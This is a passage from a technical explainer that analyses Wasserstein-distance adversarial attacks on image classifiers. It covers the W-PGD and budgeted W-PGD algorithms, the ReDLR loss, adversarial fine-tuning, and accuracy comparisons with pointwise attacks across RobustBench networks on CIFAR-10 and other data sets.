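Υ also makes each image's update depend on all the others, so at each step of W-PGD the attacker needs the gradients of all 10,000 images before moving any of them. Ordinary PGD perturbs each image independently, so the attacker can process the test set in any order and in batches of any size.

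Theory partly supports recomputing Υ on the altered images. Bartl and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for a radius above zero, where the slope depends on the gradients at the worst-case data for that radius. W-PGD uses the gradients at the data it has reached, so the theorem applies exactly only if those data are the worst case.

With the L2 ground norm, the gradient divided by its length replaces sign(∇ₓL), and Gᵢ becomes that length. The lengths cancel, so each image moves by α∇ₓL/Υ. This is ordinary gradient ascent with one step size for the whole set.

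### The projection

After a step, the changes may exceed the allowance. Let D be the root-mean-square size of all the changes so far, and write x′ᵢ for the altered version of image i. The projection shrinks every change by the same factor:

x′ᵢ ← xᵢ + (δ/D) · (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

The attack then clips all pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The published pseudocode multiplies by δ/D at every step, even when D is below δ. Taken literally, this would also scale up changes that are within the limit until they reach it. A standard projection would multiply by the smaller of 1 and δ/D, which leaves those changes as they are.

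In the general form of the algorithm, an optimal-transport solver finds the best pairing between original and altered images. Bai and colleagues skip the solver and pair each image with its own altered copy. The distance under this pairing is never less than the W2 distance, so reducing D to δ keeps the attack within the limit. Clipping altered values to the range 0 to 1 cannot increase D, because the original values lie in that range and clipping moves any value outside it closer to them.

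The shortcut weakens the attack only if another pairing is shorter. That can't happen while every change is at most half the distance between the two closest images with the same label.

Under the L-infinity ground norm, rescaling shrinks some changes unnecessarily, because only the largest change in an image counts towards the allowance. Suppose one pixel value in an image has changed by 10 on the 0-to-255 scale and another by 4. Rescaling by a factor of 0.8 reduces the changes to 8 and 3.2, but the attacker could have left the second at 4 without using more of the allowance.

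At order ∞, the step becomes α · sign(∇ₓL), as in ordinary PGD. In the same example with a limit of 8, PGD clips the changes of 10 and 4 to 8 and 4 and leaves the other images alone. Multiplying every change by 0.8 would be a different algorithm. Bai and colleagues are right that their update contains PGD as a special case, provided that the projection at order ∞ is the usual clipping.

### Why the choice of loss matters more

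Pointwise PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves an image as far when the loss is nearly flat as when it is steep, unless the gradient rounds to zero. It can also keep changing an image that the network already mislabels without weakening the attack on other images, because each image has its own perturbation limit.

In W-PGD, all images share one allowance, and images with larger gradients get more of it. Cross-entropy works badly here because its gradient is largest on images the network already confidently mislabels, where any further change is wasted. If only two classes have any real probability, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the gap between their logits has size 1 − P, where P is the probability of the correct class. The size is 0.1 for an image labelled correctly with P = 0.9, and 0.99 for one confidently mislabelled with P = 0.01. If the logit gaps respond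 equally to changes in the pixels, the mislabelled image receives a change 9.9 times as large and uses about 99% of the allowance the two images use together.

Among correctly labelled images, cross-entropy gives the least weight to those the network is most confident about. At P = 0.999, the factor is 0.001.

The DLR loss removes the dependence on the scale of the logits, but it can keep increasing after an image is misclassified. If three wrong classes have logits 6, 5 and 4, and the correct class has logit 1, the DLR loss is (6 − 1)/(6 − 4) = 2.5. Lowering the correct logit to −1 raises the loss to 3.5 but adds no error, because the image was already misclassified. This increase of 1 raises the average loss as much as moving another image from −1, the lowest value of the DLR loss, to the decision boundary at 0.

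Bai and colleagues therefore cut the DLR loss off at zero and call the result ReDLR, for "rectified DLR". With the logits in descending order z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on:

ReDLR(z, y) = −(z_y − z₍₂₎) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) if z_y = z₍₁₎, and 0 otherwise

This loss equals DLR for correctly labelled images. It is constant for mislabelled images, so their gradient is zero and the attack does not move them. They also add nothing to the sum in Υ, which makes the steps on the remaining images larger. If half of the images are already mislabelled and the rest have equal gradient norms, each of the rest moves √2 times as far as it would if none were mislabelled.

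With ReDLR, the attack does not change images that the network already misclassifies. When Bai and colleagues tested the three losses with the L-infinity ground norm, the W2 attack produced lower average accuracy than AutoAttack only when it used ReDLR.

### Broken images can come back

ReDLR stops pushing an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, so a misclassified image usually lies just past the decision boundary. Whenever the other images take the set over its allowance, the projection shrinks every perturbation by a common factor. This moves the misclassified image back towards its original, and the network may label it correctly again.

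Suppose that the squared changes to two images can total at most 2δ², and that along the attack's path image A is mislabelled once it has changed by 0.55δ and image B once it has changed by 1.4δ. The attack has so far changed A by 0.6δ and B by 1.25δ, so only A is mislabelled. The next step takes B's change to 1.45δ, and B is mislabelled too. But the squared changes now total 0.36δ² + 2.10δ² = 2.46δ², so the projection multiplies both changes by 0.90. This reduces A's change to 0.54δ and B's to 1.31δ, and neither image is mislabelled any more. An ideal attacker would have got A mislabelled and left B unchanged.

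Smaller steps reduce this shrinkage but don't eliminate it. If the changes already use the whole budget δ and the next step has size α, the scaling factor is at least δ/(δ + α). With steps of δ/50, each rescaling shrinks the changes by at most 2%. If an image's change is 5% larger than needed to cause misclassification, the image could still be classified correctly again after three steps.

When an image comes back across the boundary, its gradient is no longer zero and the attack pushes it out again, so images near the boundary can cross it repeatedly during a run. The pseudocode returns the images produced by the last projection, not the most damaging set found during the run, so whether an image near the boundary counts as broken depends partly on when the attack stops.

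The rescaling also helps the attack by trimming changes that are larger than necessary, which leaves more of the allowed change for other images. But it also trims the changes to images that have barely crossed the decision boundary.

### Steep is not the same as far

The formula dᵢ = δGᵢ/Υ changes images more when the loss on them is steeper. A steep loss often means that the decision boundary is close, so the formula doesn't match the intuition of Bai and colleagues that images far from the boundary should change more.

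If the loss were linear, an image with ReDLR loss −m would reach the boundary after a change of m/Gᵢ. Among images with the same loss, the distance to the boundary would then be inversely proportional to the gradient norm, so the formula gives the largest changes to the nearest images. We now assume that the two images from the earlier example, with gradient norms 1 and 3, both have a loss of −1.2δ.

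| | Flatter image (G = 1) | Steeper image (G = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Change needed | 1.2δ | 0.4δ |
| Change in a one-step attack | 0.45δ | 1.34δ |
| Result | Still correct | Mislabelled |

Breaking both images would take 1.44δ² + 0.16δ² = 1.6δ², which is within the allowance of 2δ². The one-step attack breaks only the steeper image, which it changes by more than three times the amount needed. A pointwise attack would also break only that image.

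Many small steps with ReDLR do better. The steeper image moves three times as fast at first, reaches the boundary at 0.4δ and stops. Υ then depends only on the flatter image, whose steps grow from 0.45α to 1.41α. If the projection acts only when the changes exceed the limit, the flatter image reaches its boundary at 1.2δ while the changes are still within the limit, and the attack succeeds on both images. The flatter image receives the larger change because ReDLR ignores the steeper one once it reaches the boundary. The sensitivity formula alone would have given the larger change to the steeper image.

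So the intuition partly describes the finished algorithm, but the attack still can't skip an image that is too hard to break. Suppose the flatter image needed a change of 3δ. Breaking it would take 9δ², more than four times the whole allowance, so an ideal attacker would leave it untouched. W-PGD keeps changing it because its gradient isn't zero, and the projection then reduces the change to the steeper image to stay within the allowance. On a robust network with thousands of images that the attack can't break, those images can use up much of the allowance that would have broken others.

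W-PGD differs from selecting the images that need the smallest perturbations first because W-PGD targets average loss, while selection targets accuracy. Moving an image halfway to the decision boundary raises its loss but does not change its predicted label. W-PGD's objective counts this partial movement, whereas selection gives each image either exactly the perturbation it needs to cross the boundary or none, except for at most one image that it splits.

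One experiment gives some idea of how much the attack misses. Bai and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slow method that looks for the smallest change that breaks each image. It broke all 1,000, with a root-mean-square change of 0.000711, or about 0.18/255. A W2 attacker with that radius could therefore break every image, but W-PGD with ReDLR and 50 steps broke 934. W-PGD took about 50 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for Carlini–Wagner, though it ran on a faster graphics card.

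The 66 misses could come from how the allowance is divided or from the direction of the steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A network that fails at 0.18/255 has very little robustness, so the miss rate on robust networks could be quite different.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The sensitivity theorem describes V(δ) only near zero, and a radius of 8/255 is usually too large for it. Bai and colleagues found this when they used V(0) + δΥ to calculate quick lower bounds on adversarial accuracy. For the pointwise attack at 8/255, the bounds for some networks were higher than the accuracy AutoAttack had measured, so those bounds were invalid. The approximation underestimated the damage because cross-entropy loss rises faster than linearly under the pointwise attack. For W2 with the L-infinity ground norm, Bai and colleagues tested the quick bounds only at 1/510 and 1/255,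 which are 16 and 8 times smaller than 8/255.

With ReDLR under W2, the straight line overestimates the loss instead, because the loss can't rise above zero. In the two-image example, the average loss starts at −1.2δ and the slope is 2.24, so the line predicts a loss of +1.04δ. The true maximum is 0, which the attacker reaches once both images are on the boundary. Each image stops contributing to the slope once its classification flips, so the curve flattens.

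Bai and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, computing their bounds with one step and again with five, and trusting the linear approximation if the two results agree. Taking many steps also helps the attack itself, because the loss then needs to be nearly linear only over a distance of about α. This mostly improves the direction in which each image moves. The attack still works by raising the average loss, not by choosing which images to get misclassified.

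A second-order formula, which would account for the curvature of the loss, is harder to obtain for W2. Bartl and colleagues give a second-order upper bound on V(δ), but only for orders above 2. Its curvature term is a kind of average over the data that gives more weight to the points where the loss curves most sharply as the order falls towards 2.

Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives an exact second-order expansion that covers W2. It requires that no single point in the data distribution have positive weight, but each image in a test set of 10,000 has weight 1/10,000. It also requires the gradient to stay away from zero, but ReDLR makes the gradient exactly zero on every misclassified image.

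## How the budgeted W2 attack divides the allowance among batches

W-PGD can test a finished network, but it's far too slow to train one. Adversarial training handles a small batch of images at a time, while Υ and the projection depend on every image in the data set.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through them (an epoch) in batches of 100 takes 500 weight updates. Pointwise PGD with 20 steps needs 20 × 100 = 2,000 image gradients per update. A full W2 attack with 20 steps needs the gradients of all 50,000 images at every step, or a million per update. The 50-step attacks that Bai and colleagues ran on the 10,000 test images in 2023 took 1 to 12 hours each on one graphics card. Attacking the training set for 20 steps takes twice as many gradients, so at that speed one weight update would take 2 to 24 hours.

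If the developer instead attacked the whole training set once per epoch, most of the training would use images designed to fool an older version of the network, because the weights change 500 times during the epoch.

### Two untested ideas from 2023

The 2023 paper proposed two ways around this problem. One skips the attack and adds the sensitivity Υ to the training loss, so that the developer minimises V(0) + δΥ. The average loss V(0) is easy to estimate from a batch, but Υ isn't, because it is the square root of an average. For example, two equal-sized batches with sensitivities 1 and 2 have a mean sensitivity of 1.5, but the sensitivity of the whole set is √((1 + 4)/2), or about 1.58.

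Bai and colleagues got around this by splitting the formula for the change in Υ. If ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, then

∇_θΥ = (1/Υ) · average of Gᵢ∇_θGᵢ

A batch gives an unbiased estimate of the average on the right. For the factor 1/Υ, the method uses the value computed from the whole training set at the end of the previous epoch. This requires one extra pass through the data per epoch, as well as differentiating the image gradients with respect to the weights.

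The other method still uses the attack, but with only one step. It moves image i by δGᵢ/Υ, again using Υ from the previous epoch, and then trains the network on the altered images. Bai and colleagues tested neither method in 2023.

### A separate radius for each batch

The budgeted W2 attack, or W-PGD-Budget, keeps the many small steps but sets a separate budget for each batch before attacking it. The name is a little confusing, because every attack in this literature has a budget.

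For a batch B, let Υ_B be the root-mean-square of the gradient norms Gᵢ of the images in that batch. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate Υ from 10% of the training images.
2. Compute Υ_B from the gradients at the unaltered images in the batch.
3. Set the batch's radius to δ_B = δ · Υ_B/Υ.
4. Run 20 steps of W-PGD on the batch as if it were the whole data set, with δ_B as the limit on the root-mean-square change.

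Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights and moves to the next batch. Because Υ changes with the weights, the algorithm keeps updating its estimate of Υ at rate η.

The formula for δ_B comes from the best one-step attack on the whole set, which moves each image by δGᵢ/Υ. The root-mean-square change within a batch is then δΥ_B/Υ, and the budgeted attack uses this value as the batch's allowance. W-PGD then redistributes the allowance among the batch's images over 20 steps.

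The same reasoning works for any order p above 1. With q = p/(p − 1), the batch's radius becomes δ(Υ_B/Υ)^(q−1). When p = ∞, the exponent is zero, so every batch gets the same radius δ, as in ordinary pointwise training.

### Why the shares add up to the total

Suppose that there are K batches of equal size, that the network's weights stay fixed, and that Υ is exact. Each Υ_B² is the average of Gᵢ² over one batch. Because the batches are equal in size, averaging these averages gives the average over the whole set:

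(1/K) Σ_B Υ_B² = (1/N) Σᵢ Gᵢ² = Υ²

The mean squared radius is therefore

(1/K) Σ_B δ_B² = (δ²/Υ²) · (1/K) Σ_B Υ_B² = δ²

If every batch stays within its own radius, the root-mean-square change over the whole set is at most δ. Together, the batch attacks therefore form a valid W2 attack, and the network's accuracy under it is an upper bound on its true W2 accuracy. If the batches differ in size, the same argument works when each δ_B² is weighted by batch size.

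For the two batches with sensitivities 1 and 2, the numbers are:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Υ_B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Radius δ_B | 0.63δ | 1.26δ | 0.95δ |
| Squared radius | 0.4δ² | 1.6δ² | δ² |

Giving both batches the radius δ would also satisfy the W2 limit, but the budgeted radii raise the loss more. To first order, the best attack on a batch raises its average loss by δ_BΥ_B. With equal radii, the average rise over the two batches is 1.5δ. With the budgeted radii, it is (0.63 × 1 + 1.26 × 2)δ/2 = 1.58δ, which equals δΥ, the most that any W2 attack can achieve to first order. Splitting the data into batches therefore doesn't weaken the attack as long as the loss is close to linear.

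### When the estimate of Υ is wrong

If the estimate of Υ is 5% too low, every radius is too large by a factor of 1/0.95, so a radius that should be 8/255 becomes about 8.4/255. The root-mean-square change can then reach 1.053δ, about 5% over the limit, and the mean squared change can exceed δ² by about 11%.

This error matters when comparing accuracies a few points apart. Under the distances assumed earlier for Carmon's network, an ideal W2 attacker with this much extra allowance would lower accuracy by another 2.6 percentage points. A tester can avoid the error by computing Υ exactly, which on a fixed network takes only one gradient for each of the 10,000 test images, compared with 200,000 gradients for a 20-step attack on the same images.

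During training, the 10% sample contains 5,000 images, which is usually enough. If half of all images have gradient norm 1 and half have norm 3, the typical sampling error in Υ is about 0.5%. The error is larger if a few images have much larger gradient norms than the rest, because the sample may contain too many or too few of them.

Changes in the weights are harder to deal with. If training reduces all the gradients by 10% but the estimate of Υ stays the same, every batch gets a radius 10% too small. A larger η makes the estimate follow such changes faster but also makes it noisier.

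Matching the allowance exactly matters less in training than in testing. The network changes slightly from batch to batch, so an epoch of training is never a single W2 attack on a fixed network. An attack that is 5% too large may still produce useful training images.

### What the fixed shares cost

An ideal budgeted attacker can't do better than an ideal W2 attacker, because any set of changes that respects the batch limits also respects the overall limit. Some changes that the overall limit allows would exceed a batch's limit. The batch limits, or radii, depend on gradients at the unaltered images, and one batch's unused allowance can't be moved to another.

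The two batches in the table have two images each, and the gradients in batch 2 are twice as steep as those in batch 1. If the loss is linear and all four images start with the same loss, the images in batch 2 are half as far from being misclassified, say 0.4δ compared with 0.8δ in batch 1.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of each image | 0.8δ | 0.4δ |
| Cost of breaking both images | 1.28δ² | 0.32δ² |
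| Allowance for the batch | 0.8δ² | 3.2δ² |
| Images the attacker can fully break | 1 | 2 |

The attacker fails to break one image in batch 1 while 2.88δ² goes unused in batch 2. A full W2 attacker could break all four images using 1.6δ² of the total 4δ². The gradient formula gives more of the allowance to the batch that needs less, for the same reason that it gives larger changes to steeper images.

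A pointwise attack of radius δ would also break all four images. The budgeted threat model doesn't always contain the pointwise one, because if a batch's radius is below δ, the attacker can't change every image in it by the full δ. Staib and Jegelka's result that a W2 attacker does at least as much damage as a pointwise attacker therefore doesn't carry over when each batch gets a fixed share of the allowance.

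The practical effect of this depends on batch size. If each batch held one image, its radius would be δGᵢ/Υ, and the attack could never correct a poor initial division of the allowance. If one batch held the whole data set, δ_B would equal δ and the attack would be full W-PGD.

Large random batches are much closer to the second case. If half the images have gradient norm 1 and half have norm 3, the radii typically differ from δ by about 13% for batches of 10 images and 4% for batches of 100. Each batch of 100 has roughly the same mix of gradient norms as the whole set, so an attacker who divides the allowance well within each batch has most of the freedom of a full W2 attacker.

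For an ideal attacker, the remaining loss comes from having a different cutoff distance in each batch. A full W2 attacker breaks every image up to one common distance. With fixed shares, the attacker may break an image at 17/255 in one batch and leave one at 15/255 in another, although breaking the closer image instead would use less of the allowance. This loss is well under half a percentage point for random batches of 100, according to a rough calculation using the distances assumed for Carmon's network. It would be larger if the images were sorted by class, since some classes are easier to attack than others.

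But W-PGD is far from ideal, so a real budgeted attack may leave accuracy higher or lower than a real full attack does. Splitting the data changes the search path as well as the limits. For example, an image that W-PGD can't break wastes allowance only within its own batch, and the projection there shrinks only that batch's changes.

With ReDLR, images that the network already mislabels add nothing to their batch's allowance. If all correctly labelled images have the same gradient norm, a batch with 10% mislabelled images and one with 30% get the same allowance per correctly labelled image.

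### Fine-tuning against the W2 attack

In 2025, Bai and colleagues proposed a way to fine-tune networks that developers had already trained, so that they would also resist Wasserstein attacks. Their method extends TRADES, which looks for the worst change to each image separately and then averages the penalties. In the W2 form, the maximum moves outside the average:

average of L(f(x), y) + β · max over W2 attacks of the average of L(f(x), f(x′))

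In the pointwise form, the attacker can solve the maximization separately for each image, so working in batches gives the same result. In the W2 form, all the images share one allowance, so the attacker must solve for them jointly. The budgeted attack instead solves a separate problem for each batch.

Bai and colleagues tested their method on a range of networks from RobustBench. The extra training improved robustness to Wasserstein attacks without changing pointwise robustness, even for networks that were already very successful.

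The gains were smaller for networks originally trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images. Bai and colleagues find it remarkable that fine-tuning on only the 50,000 original images sometimes improved them.

A W2 training attack changes some images by more than δ, which a pointwise attack never does. Training on these larger changes could make the network's predictions stable farther from the original images, which would raise W2 accuracy. But pointwise training with a larger radius would also include larger changes, so a rise in W2 accuracy doesn't show that dividing the allowance unevenly helped.

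### Can training remove the weakness?

Fine-tuning alone improved networks that were already robust, so part of their weakness to W2 attacks probably comes from how developers train robust networks. If an image survives at 8/255, pointwise training does little to distinguish whether it would fail at 9/255 or at 20/255, while training against W2 attacks does take that difference into account.

The measured improvement depends on the attack used. When Le and colleagues gave a W2 attack better candidate images and a better way of choosing among them, accuracy on three networks fell 6 to 15 points lower than under plain W-PGD. If W-PGD misses about as many breakable images after fine-tuning as before, gains measured with it are real. But if fine-tuning mainly makes the loss harder for W-PGD to climb, some of those gains would disappear under a better search. A gain of a point or two would be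 especially hard to trust, because W-PGD may overstate accuracy by several times that much.

Training cannot completely remove the W2 attacker's advantage, even if the network labels every image correctly and resists every pointwise attack at δ = 8/255. Turning an image uniformly mid-grey changes each pixel value by at most half the full range, or about 16δ. Whatever label the network gives the grey image is wrong for any picture from the other nine classes. Breaking an image this way uses at most about 254δ² of the allowance, which averages δ² per image, so a W2 attacker can always break at least one image in 254, or about 0.4%.

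That floor is too low to matter much, but real networks are far from reaching it. By the 1/k² bound given earlier, the W2 attacker could still break about 5% of the images that survive a pointwise attack, even if breaking them took changes of up to 4.5δ, or 36/255. W2 accuracy would nearly equal pointwise accuracy at 8/255 only if the network resisted changes several times larger than 8/255 on most images.

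## Measured accuracy of the three attacks on the same networks

Bai and colleagues ran the main tests of the three attacks, comparing pointwise and W2 attacks on 80 networks in 2023 and adding the budgeted attack on far fewer networks in 2025. Their best W2 attack lowered accuracy more than the pointwise attack on all 80 networks, but the W2 attack looked weaker than the pointwise attack when its loss was badly chosen.

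### The 2023 tests

Bai and colleagues took 61 L-infinity-trained networks and 19 L2-trained networks from RobustBench. They left out two ordinary networks with no robustness, one with an unusual architecture, and one on which PGD and AutoAttack gave very different accuracies. Leaving out that last network probably favours W-PGD a little, since W-PGD follows gradients like PGD.

The attacks used the CIFAR-10 test images. At 8/255, the pointwise scores are the AutoAttack results that RobustBench publishes. At 2/255 and 4/255, Bai and colleagues instead used 50 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy and DLR losses, because running AutoAttack again would have taken a long time. AutoAttack averaged 401 seconds per 100 images on a WideResNet-28-10 network and 2,369 seconds on a larger WideResNet-70-16, or about 11 and 66 hours for all 10,000 test images.

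For W2, Bai and colleagues ran 50 steps of W-PGD because nobody had published a fixed-radius W2 attack that they could use as a benchmark. They reported the same CIFAR-10 accuracies in their June 2023 preprint and added two more data sets in the published version.

### Two of the three W2 attacks lost to AutoAttack

Bai and colleagues tried W-PGD with three losses. The table gives average accuracy in percent, at a radius of 8/255 for the L-infinity networks and 1/2 for the L2 networks. The clean averages come from their results for individual networks.

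| Networks | Clean | Pointwise, AutoAttack | W2, cross-entropy | W2, DLR | W2, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 87.5 | 57.66 | 61.32 | 79.00 | 45.46 |
| L2 | 91.6 | 75.78 | 74.62 | 78.69 | 61.69 |

On the L-infinity networks, only the ReDLR version beat AutoAttack. Accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher under the cross-entropy version than under AutoAttack, and 21.3 points higher under the DLR version. Someone who tested only those two losses might have concluded that sharing the allowance among images weakens the attack.

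A W2 attacker could submit AutoAttack's altered images and leave 57.66% accuracy without running W-PGD, so that conclusion would be false. The 61.32% and 79.00% figures are higher because the search missed successful attacks that were available. The choice of loss changed the W2 score by up to 33.5 points, compared with a 12.2-point difference between AutoAttack and the best W2 attack.

DLR does poorly here, although Croce and Hein found that it made pointwise PGD stronger than cross-entropy did. W-PGD gives more of the allowance to images with larger gradients, and DLR can produce very large gradients on images that the network already mislabels, which leaves less for the images it still classifies correctly.

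The DLR loss divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so its gradient can become very large when that gap is small. Suppose the correct class has logit 1 and the three largest logits, all for wrong classes, are 6, 5 and 4. The derivative of the loss with respect to the third-largest logit is then 1.25. If the three largest logits are 6, 5.9 and 5.8 instead, the derivative is 125. The second image could take a step roughly a hundred times as large and use about 10,000 times as much of the allowance, although it is already misclassified and moving it further gains nothing. Bai and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, but it would explain why DLR did worse than cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the logits is bounded.

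ReDLR differs from DLR only on mislabelled images, so the whole improvement from 79.00% to 45.46% comes from leaving those images alone.

On the L2 networks, the cross-entropy version lowered accuracy by 1.2 points more than AutoAttack did. Bai and colleagues don't explain why cross-entropy works better there. ReDLR was again much stronger, lowering accuracy by 14.1 points more than AutoAttack did.

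### How the gap changes with the radius

Bai and colleagues also list the accuracy of each network at three radii. The averages below cover all 61 L-infinity networks. At 8/255 they differ slightly from the averages above, probably because those leave out one network. All W2 figures from here on use ReDLR.

| Radius | Average, pointwise | Average, W2 | Carmon, pointwise | Carmon, W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
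| 2/255 | 82.1 | 75.4 | 84.59 | 77.02 |
| 4/255 | 75.4 | 65.1 | 77.87 | 66.59 |
| 8/255 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 59.53 | 46.32 |

The average gap grows from 6.7 points at 2/255 to 10.4 at 4/255 and 12.3 at 8/255, but it shrinks relative to the drop in accuracy the pointwise attack causes. At 2/255, the pointwise attack lowers average accuracy by 5.4 points from its clean value and the W2 attack lowers it by 12.1, or 2.2 times as much. At 8/255, the W2 attack lowers it by only 1.4 times as much as the pointwise attack.

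The knapsack argument predicts this trend, but with a larger advantage than was measured. For Carmon's network, an ideal W2 attacker was estimated to do 4.6 times the pointwise damage at 2/255 and 2.2 times at 8/255. The measured ratios are 2.5 and 1.4.

Part of the shortfall could come from the assumptions about distances in that estimate, but W-PGD certainly missed images too. The pointwise results give an upper bound for every network in the list, as they did for Carmon's. On average, an ideal W2 attacker would leave at most 71.2% accuracy at 2/255 and 57.9% at 4/255. W-PGD left 75.4% and 65.1%, so it missed at least 4 and 7 points respectively. On 60 of the 61 networks, accuracy under W-PGD was above the bound at both radii.

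The comparison at 8/255 favors the pointwise attack, because its scores come from AutoAttack's four complementary attacks, which researchers have used for years, while the W2 scores come from one run of a new algorithm. AutoAttack may also have missed some images that a pointwise attacker could break, in which case the true pointwise accuracies are lower than the published ones. But a W2 attacker could break those images at the same radius too, so better pointwise attacks could narrow the measured gap without making the pointwise threat model stronger than the W2 one.

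### Large differences between networks

At 8/255, the gap between the pointwise and W2 scores ranges from 6.1 to 21.9 points. It exceeds 10 points on 44 of the 61 networks.

RobustBench labels networks by the first author and year of the paper that introduced them. Andriushchenko 2020 has the smallest gap and Chen 2020 has the largest. Wang 2023 has the highest pointwise accuracy in the list, and Gowal 2021 has the highest W2 accuracy. Chen, Wang and Gowal each have several networks in the list, and the table shows the one that fits each description. The TRADES network is the one Zhang and colleagues released with their method in 2019.

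| Network | Pointwise, 8/255 | W2, 8/255 | Gap | W2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko 2020 | 43.93 | 37.86 | 6.07 | 55.83 |
| Chen 2020 | 51.56 | 29.66 | 21.90 | 51.23 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 40.05 | 13.03 | 60.30 |
| Carmon 2019 | 59.53 | 46.32 | 13.21 | 66.59 |
| Gowal 2021 | 66.11 | 59.34 | 6.77 | 73.27 |
| Wang 2023 | 70.69 | 55.17 | 15.52 | 73.95 |

The networks rank differently under the pointwise and W2 attacks. Wang 2023 drops from first place under the pointwise attack to third under W2. A network labelled Rebuffi 2021, trained with extra images, drops from third to nineteenth. Its accuracy is 66.58% under the pointwise attack and 47.97% under W2.

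A small gap does not necessarily mean that a network resists W2 attacks unusually well. As the last column shows, a W2 attacker with a radius of 4/255 has enough allowance on all six networks to break every image that AutoAttack broke at 8/255. An ideal W2 attack at 4/255 would therefore leave accuracy no higher than in the first column.

On the Andriushchenko network, W-PGD reduced accuracy to 55.83% at 4/255, when a reduction to 43.93% was achievable, so it fell at least 11.9 percentage points short of the strongest possible attack. On the Gowal network, it fell at least 7.2 points short. On the Chen network, it reduced accuracy to slightly below the level used as the achievable bound.

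W-PGD may therefore be much better at finding adversarial examples on some networks than on others. The Chen network may be weak against W2 attacks in general, or W-PGD may just work well on it. The ranking is uncertain for the same reason, since a network can move up simply because W-PGD works poorly on it. The average gap is more reliable than the gap for any single network.

Training with synthetic images doesn't reliably predict a small gap either. Three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2021 with 100 million synthetic images have gaps of 6.8 to 8.5 points. The two Wang networks, also trained with synthetic images, have gaps of 15.3 and 15.5 points.

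Random variation in the choice of test images is a much smaller concern. With 10,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about half a percentage point, and even the smallest gap in the table is much larger. Bai and colleagues report no repeated runs, but W-PGD as they describe it starts from the unaltered images and makes no random choices, so repeating it on the same images should give almost the same score. The results for the 61 networks are not fully independent, because all the attacks use the same test images and many of the networks share training methods.

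### L2 networks and other data sets

The W2 attack has a similar advantage when an L2 ground norm measures the change to each image. These are the averages for the 19 networks with L2 training:

| L2 radius | Pointwise | W2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 88.7 | 84.2 | 4.5 |
| 1/4 | 85.3 | 77.0 | 8.3 |
| 1/2 | 75.8 | 61.7 | 14.1 |

At the largest radius, the gap on individual networks runs from 9.3 to 20.4 points. (The published table of these results has a misprinted heading. It gives the last radius as 1/8 and names the L-infinity norm, but the averages match the separately reported L2 results at 1/2.)

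These numbers don't show whether the L2 or the L-infinity ground norm gives W2 attackers more of an advantage, because the networks differ and there is no exact way to match an L2 radius of 1/2 with an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

The published version adds CIFAR-100 and a subset of 5,000 ImageNet images. CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, while the ImageNet images are typically 224 by 224 pixels. Bai and colleagues attacked the L-infinity networks on the RobustBench leaderboards for both data sets. RobustBench had no L2 networks for either.

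Accuracy was again lower under W2 than under the pointwise attack. Bai and colleagues present the results as scatter plots without listing the numbers, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The pointwise attack was weaker than in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, because Bai and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD at every radius, including 8/255. AutoAttack might have succeeded on some of the images where PGD failed, which would make the difference smaller.

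Still, the additional data sets make it less likely that the W2 advantage is specific to CIFAR-10. The advantage remained on ImageNet, where an image of that size has about 150,000 pixel values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

### A milder pointwise attack in 2025

Bai and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of five networks under pointwise and W2 attacks before fine-tuning them. The TRADES network scored 57.05% under the pointwise attack and 42.99% under the W2 attack, a gap of 14.1 points.

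The pointwise score comes from 20-step PGD. If this is the same TRADES network that RobustBench distributes, AutoAttack had already lowered its accuracy to 53.08%, which would reduce the gap from 14.1 points to 10.1. The W2 attack also lowered accuracy less than W-PGD did in 2023, when it left 40.05%. Taking the stronger result for each threat model gives a gap of 13.0 points, as in the table above.

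The choice of pointwise attack noticeably changes the size of the 2025 gap but not its direction. PGD would have to overstate TRADES's accuracy by more than 14 points to erase the gap, and the AutoAttack results suggest that PGD overstates it by about 4.

### All three attacks together

In 2025, Bai and colleagues also compared the pointwise, full W2 and budgeted W2 attacks on the same networks. In every comparison, the budgeted attack left accuracy 6.6 to 13.9 points lower than the pointwise attack did and 0.03 to 7.3 points higher than the full W2 attack did.

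To see how much the fixed batch allowances cost, one can calculate the share of the W2 advantage that the budgeted attack keeps:

share kept = (pointwise accuracy − budgeted accuracy) / (pointwise accuracy − full W2 accuracy)

A share of 100% would mean that dividing the allowance among batches beforehand does not weaken the attack. A share of 0% would mean that the budgeted attack is no better than the pointwise one.

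The budgeted attack kept about half of the W2 attack's advantage on two networks trained without extra data, and nearly all of it on two trained with 20 million synthetic images.

Bai and colleagues call the budgeted attack "slightly less effective" than the full one. That description fits the networks trained with synthetic images, but not those where the budgeted attack loses half of the advantage. A difference of up to 7.3 points is also large compared with the gains researchers usually try to measure with these attacks.

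The batch limits alone probably don't explain such a large loss, because the earlier estimate put their effect at well under half a percentage point for an ideal attacker with random batches of 100 images. But W-PGD isn't an ideal attacker, and it may benefit from moving allowance between batches during the attack in ways the estimate doesn't capture.

The estimate of the sensitivity Υ may also be too high, which would make every batch's radius too small. With the distances assumed for Carmon's network, the radii would have to be roughly 15% too small to raise accuracy under an ideal attack by 7 points. Sampling alone would rarely cause an error that large.

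The opposite error, an estimate of Υ that is slightly too low, could hide a larger real difference and so explain part of the near tie on the other networks. A difference of 0.03 points is three images in 10,000. Repeated runs would help, because the sample used to estimate Υ and the division into batches can both vary from run to run. The paper reports neither repeated runs nor error bars.

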